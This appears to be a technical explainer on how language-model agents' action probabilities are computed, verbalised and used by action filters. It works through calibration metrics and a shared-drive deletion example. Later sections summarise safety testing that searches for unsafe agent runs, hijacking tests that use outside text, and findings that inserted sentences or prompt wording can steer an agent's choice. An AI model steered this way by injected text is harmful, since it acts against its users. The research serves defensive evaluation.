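# Verbalised probabilities as action likelihoods in language-model agents

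## What the probability of an action can mean

A verbalised probability is a number that a language model writes in its output as the probability of an action or an answer. Developers use these numbers in agents, programs in which a language model proposes actions, such as sending an email or running a command, and other software carries them out. When a developer asks the model for its options, it can list several actions with a probability beside each. An action filter, a step between proposal and execution, can then use the numbers to pass, block or re-rank an action, or escalate it to a person.

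Asking a model to state the probability of an action takes little compute and works with any model that produces text. But "the probability of an action" can mean how often the model takes it, how often some trusted party would take it, or the chance that it is the right thing to do. These values can differ widely, and a filter that works well with one may do harm with another.

### Tokens, models and agents

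A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the estimate in Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a token is about four characters long, so that 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

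p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature T controls how random the output is. The result is the next-token distribution. Software draws one token from it, adds the token to the text, and repeats until the output is complete.

Suppose a model can choose among only three tokens, "archive", "ask" and "delete", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which cuts the probability of "delete" by more than four fifths without any change to the model. Another common setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens before one is sampled. In Google's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only A and B, so the deployed system never produces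 C despite the probability the model gives it. Even a simple question about a model's behaviour therefore has no answer until the settings are specified.

Developers train a base model only to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. Nearly all agents run on the resulting instruction-tuned models. The further training also changes the next-token distribution, so numbers from a base model do not carry over to the instruction-tuned version.

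An agent's action usually takes many tokens, and many different texts can produce the same action. "Move the 2019 files to the archive" and "archive everything from 2019" have different token probabilities but the same effect on the drive, and the effect is what matters for filtering.

### Three meanings

The probability of an action can mean how often the model takes it, how often experienced people take it, or how often it is right. Suppose a user asks an assistant agent on a Wednesday to put a dentist appointment in the calendar for next Friday. Some people would mean the Friday two days away, others the one after it. The action is to enter the appointment for the nearer Friday without asking. With invented numbers, the probability could be 0.95 that the model does this, 0.10 that an experienced human assistant does, since most of them ask which Friday, and 0.50 that the nearer Friday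 is the right one.

The figure of 0.95 describes the model's own behaviour. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the "action likelihood" as the total probability of all the token sequences that express a choice of a given action. The researchers used it in a survey in which 28 models chose between two actions in 680 morally ambiguous scenarios and 687 clear ones. Because models react to the wording of a question, they also defined an average over several wordings, and the survey used six forms of each question. They left the weighting of the forms to the analyst, and different weights can give different results. A model therefore has no single rate of taking an action in a situation, only a rate under a given prompt or mix of prompts.

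The figure of 0.10 comes from a reference policy, a source of behaviour that the designer treats as acceptable, such as people doing the same task or a model the designer trusts. The number depends on which people are chosen. For example, assistants who know the caller's habits might enter the nearer Friday without hesitating.

The figure of 0.50 is the chance that the action is correct or, where several actions would do, acceptable. The other two figures are rates at which a model or person chooses an action. If they choose one action at a time, those rates sum to 1 across the options, but the chances of being right need not. Suppose the agent could also open the dentist's confirmation email and copy the date from it. Say the model does this in 2% of runs, human assistants do it 30% of the time, and it gives the right date 99% of the time. The two options' chances of being right then add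 up to 1.49. So if a prompt makes the model's numbers sum to 1, those numbers cannot be chances of being right unless exactly one of the listed options is right.

The email option also shows that a rare action may be excellent, so a filter that treats rarity as a warning may flag good actions. Filters that keep an agent close to familiar behaviour use the rate at which the reference policy takes each action. The chance that an action is right is used instead by filters that send doubtful decisions to a person.

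### Three ways to get a number

A designer can compute an action's token-level likelihood by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the action's text, given the tokens before it. The designer can also run the model many times on the same input and measure how often it chooses the action, which is the sampled frequency. Both describe the behaviour of the model that is run, so they describe the reference policy only if that model is the reference policy.

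A verbalised probability is more flexible. The designer can ask for the model's own rate, for what a careful office worker would do, or for the chance that the action is right. The model will give a number each time, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the number measures the quantity requested. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make a similar point about confidence in answers. They note that token probabilities exist by construction, whereas verbalised confidence has to be elicited and varies with the phrasing of the prompt. Verbalised confidence also conflates whether the model registers its uncertainty internally with whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words. A model can do well on token probabilities and badly on verbalised ones, or the reverse.

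Builders still use verbalised probabilities, most often because they cannot access token probabilities. Interfaces that do provide token probabilities give them as logarithms, called "logprobs". As early as 2023, Scherrer and colleagues had to use sampling instead, partly because the interfaces to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 gave no direct access to token probabilities.

The leading providers have since further restricted access to log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that requests for them fail unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which turns off the text that many current models generate before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same condition for the next generation. The two strongest models that the guide covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no "none" setting, though GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The entry for 3 September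 in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log probabilities.

Google promoted log probabilities to developers, then stopped returning them for its Gemini 3.X models. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* showed developers how to request log probabilities for each chosen token and for up to 20 alternatives, using the example of classifying a restaurant comment as positive, negative or neutral. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they were getting an error message that Gemini 3 and 3.1 did not support the feature. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug or a decision, the reply was that log probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. LossFunctionary got much the same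 reply in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* about a newer Google interface that lacks the fields altogether. Google's reference page for the older interface still lists the fields but doesn't name the models that return them, so a builder has to test the particular model.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the log-probability field in its responses empty. However, developers who run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines can read every logit.

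Even with full access to token probabilities, reasoning would make an action's probability hard to measure. Suppose the model writes a page of reasoning that ends with a decision to archive the old files. The token "archive" may then have a probability of 0.99, but only given that page. Another run might end with a decision to ask the owner. The action's overall probability is an average over all the pages the model could have written, and a single run produces only one of them. For some models, OpenAI provides token probabilities only when reasoning is switched off, but these describe a system that acts without reasoning, which may choose differently from the agent in use.

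Sampled frequency works even when the model reasons before acting, because each run includes its own reasoning, but it requires many runs. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one output per call, so a hundred runs take a hundred calls, and an agent may face dozens of decisions in one task. Rare actions require even more runs. If a model takes an action once in a thousand runs, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time, and a builder needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Asking the model to list the possible actions with a probability for each takes only one reply.

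### Measures of error

The usefulness of written probabilities depends on how close they are to the quantity they are meant to give. When that quantity is the chance of being right, the standard measures need a stated probability for each case and a judgement of right or wrong. In an invented example that works for all of these measures, a model proposes 20 actions, giving ten of them a 0.9 chance of being right and the other ten a 0.3 chance. Eight of the first ten turn out to be right, as do two of the other ten.

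A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed rates, so about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% should come true. Here the claims made at 0.9 came true 80% of the time and those made at 0.3 came true 20% of the time, so the model is overconfident in both groups. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A model that always writes 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

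To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst groups the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. In the example, ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.10. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins, a choice that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say researchers rarely justify. It is also easy to game. Ten of the 20 actions were right, so writing 0.5 beside every action would bring the ECE to zero.

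The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated number and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. The example gives (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.49 + 8 × 0.09) / 20 = 0.17. Writing 0.5 throughout exploits a weakness in ECE, but it gives a worse Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

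AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly picked right action has a higher number than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten right and ten wrong actions form 100 pairs, of which 64 are in the correct order, 32 are ties and 4 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is (64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80. A coin toss would score 0.50. Lowering every stated number by 0.1 leaves the ranking as it was and repairs the calibration completely:

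| Numbers written for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 for all | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first row is good enough for a filter that only needs to pick the better of two actions. It may not be for a filter that compares each number with a fixed threshold, because an action with a true rate of 0.8 would pass a threshold of 0.85.

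People building agents can rarely look up how well a model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Comparing the written probabilities with behaviour, either the model's own or a reference policy's, requires a different measure because there are no right or wrong answers to score against. One option is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For example, the distance between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. Total variation distance equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of actions, which makes it a fair summary of the whole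 list, although it can still hide a serious error in one entry.

### The shared-drive example

An office agent is asked to free space on a shared drive. The reference policy is how the office's own staff behave when they get the same request. A developer asks the model to list its possible actions with a probability for each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Reference policy | Written by the model | Absolute difference | Model ÷ reference |
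|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.83 |
| Ask the owner | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Delete duplicates | 0.099 | 0.15 | 0.051 | 1.5 |
| Delete the whole folder | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 50 |

The differences sum to 0.20, so the total variation distance is 0.10, which most people would call a decent match. The model also ranks the four actions correctly, but it overstates the probability of the last one, deleting the whole folder, by a factor of fifty. Over a thousand such requests, the staff would delete the folder once, while the model's written probability implies fifty deletions.

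Total variation distance does not capture this. If the model had written 0.001 for deleting the folder, which is the staff's rate, and 0.199 for deleting duplicates, the distance would still be 0.10. The measure counts a shift of 0.049 the same whichever actions it affects. But a filter that blocks every action with a probability below 0.01 would stop the folder's deletion if it used the staff's rate and allow it if it used the model's original probability. Calibration scores have a related limitation. Frontier models can take actions at very low probabilities, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, and the standard metrics miss these actions.

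The 0.05 is wrong by this much only if it estimates how often the staff delete the folder. If the agent itself deletes the folder in one run out of twenty, 0.05 accurately describes the agent's behaviour, and a filter that treats it as the staff's rate will allow the deletion.

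## How token probabilities become action likelihoods

A developer who can read the probabilities of the tokens in a command can use them to calculate how often the agent deletes the folder, without asking the model for an estimate. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on how long the action's text is, how many ways it can be phrased, which alternatives the developer lists, and what the model wrote before acting.

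### From tokens to actions

Suppose the agent writes a deletion as two tokens, "delete" and "folder". If "delete" has a probability of 0.02 after the prompt, and "folder" has a probability of 0.5 after "delete", the whole text has a likelihood of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. In general, for a prompt x and an action text a with tokens w(1) to w(n):

P(a | x) = p(w(1) | x) × p(w(2) | x, w(1)) × … × p(w(n) | x, w(1), …, w(n−1))

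Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product for a long text becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes GLAM, an early agent built on this calculation. GLAM played a text version of a navigation game with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". At each step it computed the log-likelihood of all six commands, applied a softmax, and drew a command from the resulting distribution. Since the softmax undoes the logarithm, each command's probability was its likelihood divided by the total for all six.

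With invented numbers, the same procedure on the shared drive looks like this:

| Action | Likelihood of the text | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 0.0120 | 0.600 |
| Ask the owner | 0.0060 | 0.300 |
| Delete duplicates | 0.0015 | 0.075 |
| Delete the whole folder | 0.0005 | 0.025 |

An agent that draws from the last column can only take actions on the list, so nobody has to work out which command a free-form sentence meant. But scoring every command takes a lot of computation. GLAM needed a separate pass through the model for each command at every step, and Carta and colleagues had to spread the work over several copies of the model. This is manageable with six commands, but hardly with the thousands available to an agent with a command line.

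Labelling the candidate actions with letters allows the model to score them all in a single pass. Kong (2026), in *Omni-JEV*, used this method for a voice assistant that must choose whether to listen, start speaking, continue, stop, or resume an interrupted reply. The prompt lists the five actions as A to E, the software reads the logit of each letter where the answer begins, and a softmax over those five logits gives the probabilities. Because each label is one token, each action's likelihood has only one factor, regardless of the action's length or phrasing.

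The order of the options can affect their probabilities. If "delete the whole folder" gets 0.08 as option A and 0.02 as option D, its position alone determines whether it passes a floor of 0.05. Kong shuffled the candidates during training so that no letter stood for a fixed action, but notes that this does not establish that the trained model is unaffected by order. A developer can check by presenting the same options in different orders, and can then average each action's probabilities. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put each option in each position once.

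Another shortcut works for agents that call software tools. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), the agent has 17 possible actions, which are using one of 16 tools or replying to the user. The probability of using a tool is the probability of starting a tool call multiplied by the probability of that tool's name, and the remaining probability is assigned to the reply. If a call starts with probability 0.7 and the name "delete" then has probability 0.1, the agent uses the delete tool with probability 0.07. This method is quick, but it ignores the tool's arguments. On the shared drive, deleting duplicates and deleting the whole folder could be calls to the same tool, and a filter based only on the tool's name could not distinguish them.

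### Length

Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number that is at most 1, so longer texts tend to be less likely. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* with an agent for the cooking game Overcooked. In one situation, the best move was "pick up the tomato", which was at a disadvantage only because it has more tokens than the alternative, "serve the dish".

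One remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which amounts to scoring each action by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This can change the comparison a good deal. An action of two tokens at 0.5 each has a likelihood of 0.25, and an action of six tokens at 0.8 each has a likelihood of 0.26, so the model is about equally likely to write either. Their geometric means are 0.5 and 0.8. Normalising these over the pair gives the second action a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.51 when the raw likelihoods are normalised.

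Tan and colleagues found that averaging per token overcorrects, because the later tokens of a word are nearly certain once the first has appeared. In their game, "chop" consisted of the tokens "ch" and "op". The first usually had a probability between 0 and 20%, and the second then had 90 to 99%. If these probabilities were 0.10 and 0.95, the word's likelihood would be 0.095 but its per-token average would be 0.31, so splitting "chop" into two tokens would triple its score. They divided by the number of words instead, which leaves "chop" at 0.095.

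Whether to correct for length depends on what the number is for. The uncorrected product is the probability that the model writes exactly this text, and a long text is less likely to appear word for word. The averages are not the probability of any event, but they can work well as scores for choosing among candidates. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) sampled ten actions and picked the one whose token probabilities had the highest mean or the highest minimum, depending on the task. This beat majority voting by 1.3 percentage points on writing shell commands, 6.6 on online shopping and 4.7 on a household game. These gains did not require good calibration, which makes sense because choosing the best candidate only requires a ranking.

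A fixed floor on the product of token probabilities works poorly because the product shrinks as actions get longer. A harmless email of 40 tokens at 0.9 each has a likelihood of 0.015, so a floor of 0.05 would block it, along with nearly everything else of that length. Averaging over tokens removes this problem but creates a worse one, because it can hide a single improbable token. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token command have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the name of the folder to delete, has 0.01. The product is 0.009, but the geometric mean per token is 0.63, which looks unremarkable. Using the lowest token probability would reveal the unlikely folder name, but it would also flag an email that opens with an unusual but harmless word.

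### Wording

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the likelihood of one text, but an action can usually be phrased in many ways. Suppose the agent can phrase a deletion as "delete the folder", "remove the folder" or "erase the folder", with likelihoods of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. A rule that blocks any text with a likelihood below 0.05 would block all three, although the deletion's total likelihood is 0.10. This is useful if the deletion is dangerous, but the rule blocks it only because its likelihood is split across phrasings, and would also block a harmless action split the same way. An auditor who looks for dangerous actions by checking for texts with a likelihood above 0.05 would miss the deletion.

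Strings that mean the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a correct answer can receive a lower probability than a wrong one that has fewer synonyms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the top option is safe as long as the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With listed options at 0.55 and 0.35, the unlisted strings hold 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so even if every unlisted string were a synonym of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45. But its true probability could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, so this test can't determine whether it should pass a filter with a threshold of 0.40.

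The full solution is to add up every text that amounts to the same action. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, define an action's probability this way:

π(a | h) = Σ P(v | h), summed over all token sequences v for which N(v) = a

Here h is the history of the task so far, and N is a rule that converts each text to a standard form without changing its effect. The definition matches the "action likelihood" that Scherrer and colleagues used for moral choices. N is hard to write. *CausalPlan* (2025) uses simple text processing to merge variants such as "put_onion_in_pot()" and "put_onion_In_Pot", and adds their probabilities. Rules about capitals and punctuation can't merge the shell commands "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl", because recognising that they list the same files in the same order takes some knowledge of the command. In Wang and colleagues' shell tasks, five sampled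 answers failed to produce a single majority command 86% of the time, partly because equivalent commands can be written differently.

Pooling also makes the resulting probability less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical illustration in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but the total stays at 0.60. A filter with a threshold of 0.30 would pass "urgent review" under the first prompt and block it under the second if it used that phrase's probability alone, but would pass it under both if it used the total.

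Small changes in an action's wording also affect its likelihood. Tan and colleagues advise writing "pick up the tomato" rather than "pick up tomato", because leaving out the article makes the probability of "tomato" extremely low. They also found that mentioning an object several times in the description of the scene raises the likelihood of actions that involve it. Anyone who can write part of the prompt, not only the agent's designer, can use this to steer the agent.

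### Restricting the list

In the table for the shared drive, the four listed texts had a total likelihood of only 0.02. The other 98% belonged to other phrasings, opening remarks such as "Sure, I'll start by", and unlisted actions. Normalising hides this, because the third column would be identical if the four texts had held 90% of the probability in the same proportions. The column would be far more trustworthy in that case.

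An unlikely action can get a high probability if the other listed actions are even less likely. Suppose the developer had listed only the two deletions. Their likelihoods of 0.0015 and 0.0005 would normalise to 0.75 and 0.25, so deleting the whole folder, which had a probability of 0.025 on the longer list, would pass almost any floor. The softmax can't assign probability to "none of these" unless the developer includes it as an option.

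Normalising also magnifies measurement errors. Dixon derives a bound on the normalised error that is inversely proportional to the total probability of the listed phrases. Under this bound, an error of 0.03 in the raw figures can become 0.075 when that total is 80%, and 0.30 when it is 20%. The total is therefore worth recording before normalising, and a small total is a reason to distrust the result.

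Developers can restrict a model's output to valid actions in two ways, which give different action probabilities. GLAM computed the likelihood of each complete action and then normalised these likelihoods. Many deployed agents instead apply the restriction as the model generates each token. Software sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the rest. Fujikawa and colleagues define action probabilities with this second method because it yields the distribution of actions that such an agent sends to its environment.

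An agent might have two permitted commands, "archive files" and "delete folder", whose first tokens each have a probability of 0.01. After "archive", the token "files" has a probability of 0.9. After "delete", the token "folder" has a probability of only 0.1, because the model is much more likely to continue with "duplicates", which the format does not allow. The complete commands have likelihoods of 0.009 and 0.001, so normalising at the end gives deletion of the folder a probability of 0.10. Under token-by-token restriction, the first step is an even choice between "archive" and "delete", and only "folder" can follow "delete". The agent now deletes the folder half the time, and most of those deletions result from the restriction. A developer who computes 0.10 for this agent will underestimate the probability of deletion by a factor of five.

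### Reasoning before the action

For an agent that reasons before it acts, the likelihood of an action is an average over every reasoning trace, or stretch of reasoning, that the model could have written. *LeAct* (2026), which presents a method for training models on expert game moves, gives the formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the situation, y is the action, and the sum runs over every possible trace z. There are too many traces to compute the sum exactly, so a developer has to estimate it by sampling some of them.

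The probability of an action measured after a single trace can be far from the average across traces. Suppose that in 95% of traces the agent decides to leave the folder alone, after which deletion has a probability of 0.001, and in the other 5% it decides to delete the folder, after which deletion has a probability of 0.98. The overall likelihood of deletion is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.98 ≈ 0.05, but a developer who samples only one trace will usually see 0.001 and occasionally 0.98.

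Measurements suggest that the reasoning a model writes largely determines its action. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the log-probability of the reasoning with that of the action that followed, over 1,000 samples for each of five tasks. In four tasks, the action's average log-probability rounded to 0.0, which corresponds to a probability near 1, while the reasoning averaged between −2.2 and −37.6. In the fifth, a household task, the averages were −0.4 for the action and −20.3 for the reasoning. Adding the two gives the log-probability of that exact reasoning followed by the action, and the corresponding probability is tiny for any action. For training, they added only 20% to 50% of the reasoning's log-probability to the action's. This helped the training, but the weighted sum does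 not correspond to the probability of the action or any other event.

The difference between two likelihoods for the same action can be more informative than either alone. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) computes an action's average log-likelihood twice, once with the latest reasoning in the context and once with only earlier reasoning. If the likelihood barely falls without the latest reasoning, the model can usually still produce the action, which suggests that it could have skipped that round of thinking. A large fall means that the likelihood depended on the latest reasoning.

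*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of how an action's probability changes during reasoning. The researchers had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. For 1,276 of these decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning trace at up to 80 points, added a fixed text that forced an immediate answer, and used a softmax to convert the logits of the four moves into probabilities.

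The forced-choice probability of the move that the model eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace, not much above the 0.25 of a random guess, and 0.92 over the last quarter. The rise was nearly the same when the researchers looked only at the text before any move was first mentioned as a candidate, so it did not come simply from the model repeating a word it had already written. The preferred move changed for the last time at a median of 0.49 of the way through the trace, so about half of the reasoning typically came after the choice had settled. Before that point, the preferred move changed six times on average. Even when its probability was above 0.9, the preferred move later changed in 8.9% of cases.

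So the "probability of moving left" in one decision could be 0.35 or 0.92, depending on where in the trace someone reads it. The early number describes what the model does when its reasoning is cut short, not the average over traces. Okcu and colleagues found that moves forced before any reasoning were distributed much more unevenly than moves made after it. The late number predicts the current run extremely well. At the last cut, the forced move matched the actual one in every decision. That is a weakness for a filter, because if almost every action has a high probability by the time the agent is ready to take it, a floor applied then will let almost everything through, including the rare bad decision.

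Another experiment in the study tested whether the reasoning trace or the situation determines a move's probability. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The move that matched the borrowed reasoning received a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, while the move the model had originally made in that situation received 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct switched the forced choice to that move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had a probability of 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. These results come from one fairly small model in one simple game, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the dependence on the trace is consistent with what Zhai and colleagues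 measured in quite different tasks.

### Searching the output distribution

A single run can give a misleading picture of an agent's behaviour, but a developer with full access to the model can examine many possible runs and weight them by likelihood. Lin, Suri and colleagues built a system called BOA to do this for safety testing (*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, 2026). Standard tests run an agent once per task and record whether the result was safe. They often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Deployed agents usually sample their tokens, so they can take paths that never occur in such a test.

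BOA starts from a complete description of the setting: the model, the decoding method, the prompt, the tools and their environment, a judge that labels runs as safe or unsafe, and a likelihood budget ε. The budget determines how improbable a run may be before the search ignores it. Because likelihood shrinks with length, a fixed floor would exclude every long run, and BOA uses a relative one:

τ(n) = ε × L(n)

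L(n) is the expected likelihood of the first n tokens of a run drawn from the agent. If that value is 10⁻¹⁰ for 50 tokens and ε is 0.01, a 50-token run stays in the search if its likelihood is at least 10⁻¹². Adjusting the threshold for length in this way solves the length problem of a simple floor. The wording problem remains because the threshold applies to each text separately, so a harmful action whose probability is spread over many unusual phrasings could fall below it in all of them.

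BOA searches by building a tree. It extends the text four tokens at a time, covering a variety of openings first and then going deeper where the judge's scores suggest danger. When the model completes a tool call, the environment runs it and returns the result, and a new tree begins from there. The safety score is the total likelihood of the safe runs within the budget divided by the total likelihood of all runs within the budget. If the search finds three runs with likelihoods of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the judge labels the last one unsafe, the score is 0.05 / 0.06 ≈ 0.83.

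Lin and colleagues tested four open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families on 72 prompts. On the prompts that all four models had passed under greedy decoding, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.88, so BOA had found unsafe runs for some of those prompts. Over all 72 prompts, the two best models averaged 0.53 and 0.52. These scores should not be read as the share of real runs that would be safe. The researchers chose the prompts to include many on which the models disagree. They also describe the score in the experiments as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe, and the search seeks out unsafe runs. BOA counts malformed tool calls as safe because they never execute, which inflates the scores of weak models. The scores are more convincing for comparing models or defences under the same search.

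The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average. That is reasonable for testing before release but far too slow for filtering each action as it comes up. The search also requires token probabilities, which the leading providers mostly withhold.

### What the number describes

BOA's list of inputs is a good guide to what any token-level likelihood depends on. The decoding settings can turn a substantial probability into zero. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, "archive" has a probability of 0.8 at the decisive token and "delete" has 0.2. The Llama models in the BOA tests ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9. The lower temperature raises "archive" to 0.91 and reduces "delete" to 0.09. Top-p then removes "delete" entirely, because "archive" alone exceeds 0.9.

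The prompt can matter as much. In seven tests that used outside text to try to hijack the agent, Lin and colleagues added an instruction not to trust such text, and the score of Qwen2.5 14B rose from 0.42 to 0.93. A more general safety reminder lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.40 to 0.33. The software around the model has a similar influence because it controls how much of the history the model receives and whether the model plans before acting. Fujikawa and colleagues therefore assign action probabilities only to combinations of model and software. Developers have to measure the likelihoods again after any change to the prompt, settings or software.

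Even a perfect measurement describes only the agent, not a separate reference policy such as the behaviour of the office staff. A developer also cannot assume that a model trained on human text reproduces the spread of human behaviour. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback concentrate their probability on a smaller set of texts than their base models do.

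A model can assign a high likelihood to a wrong action. Across all the points where Okcu and colleagues forced a choice in the grid, the model's preferred move was on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model had correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Fujikawa and colleagues tested 100 models in a text-based household game and found that the average log-likelihood a model assigned to recorded actions was a poor predictor of its own success rate (correlation 0.20). The pattern of which actions a model rated more likely in which situations predicted success much better (correlation 0.88), but only by comparison with other models whose success rates were already known.

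Token probabilities contain information about correctness. Dixon sorted the market outlook in 200 records of financial commentary into four categories, and got 88.5% right using the probabilities of phrases, compared with 81.5% using numbers that the same model wrote out. But in a separate experiment where the true probabilities were known exactly, the uncertainty in the model's raw wording was almost uncorrelated with the true uncertainty. To recover the true probabilities, Dixon had to fit a correction on 240 scenarios where they were known. Applying the method to a different kind of decision would require new cases and a new check.

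## How a model writes probabilities for a list of actions

A developer who can't read token probabilities can ask the model to write a probability for each action. The model samples these numbers one token at a time, like any other text, even though they look like a measurement of its behaviour.

### One call, step by step

The developer starts with a prompt that describes the situation and asks for actions with probabilities. For the shared drive, it could read:

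> The office needs free space on its shared drive. List four actions the staff might take, with the probability that they would take each one. Return JSON with the fields "action" and "probability".

The model writes the list in JSON, a text format that software can read easily. It writes "archive old files", then 0.50, then each remaining action followed by its number, ending with "delete the whole folder" and 0.05. The developer's software then parses the reply, and may have to work out whether "5" means 5% and whether two entries describe the same action. It often divides each number by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1, then passes them to the filter.

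The model samples the number it writes beside an action, so the number can vary between calls. Suppose that after "delete the whole folder" and "0.", the next token is "05" with probability 0.5, "01" with 0.3 and "10" with 0.2. A filter that blocks anything below 0.03 will block the deletion in 30% of calls and allow it in the rest, even if the drive and the agent stay the same. Over many calls, the written number averages 0.048. That average is steadier than a single reply, but the agent may delete the folder far more or less often than 4.8% of the time.

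A model can also write very stable digits that are wrong. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) had models estimate the probability of everyday statements and measured the entropy of the number's first token, a measure of how unpredictable that token is. When two OpenAI models reasoned and then gave one estimate, the entropy was 0.90 and 0.68 bits, less than the 1 bit of a coin toss. Asking for several estimates at once raised the entropy. The spread of the digits therefore depends partly on the form of the prompt, and a model that writes 0.05 every time may just have a strong tendency to write that number.

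No step in the call looks up the likelihood of an action and copies it into the reply. In the notation of Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, the model draws the candidates y and their written probabilities p̂ together from its output distribution π, given the prompt x:

(y₁, p̂₁), …, (y_k, p̂_k) ~ π(· | x)

The written numbers may still be informative. Training text contains many statements about how often people do things, and a model can learn from them to write numbers that track real rates. A developer has to test this learned association for each kind of task.

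The probabilities a model writes can be far from its own choices. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose destinations for flights from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, it returned the same destination in every run when prompted for just one, but when prompted for a distribution, it spread the probability over about 35 destinations. Temperature also affected the written probabilities, with the top five destinations holding 58% of the total at 0.2 and 46% at 1.0.

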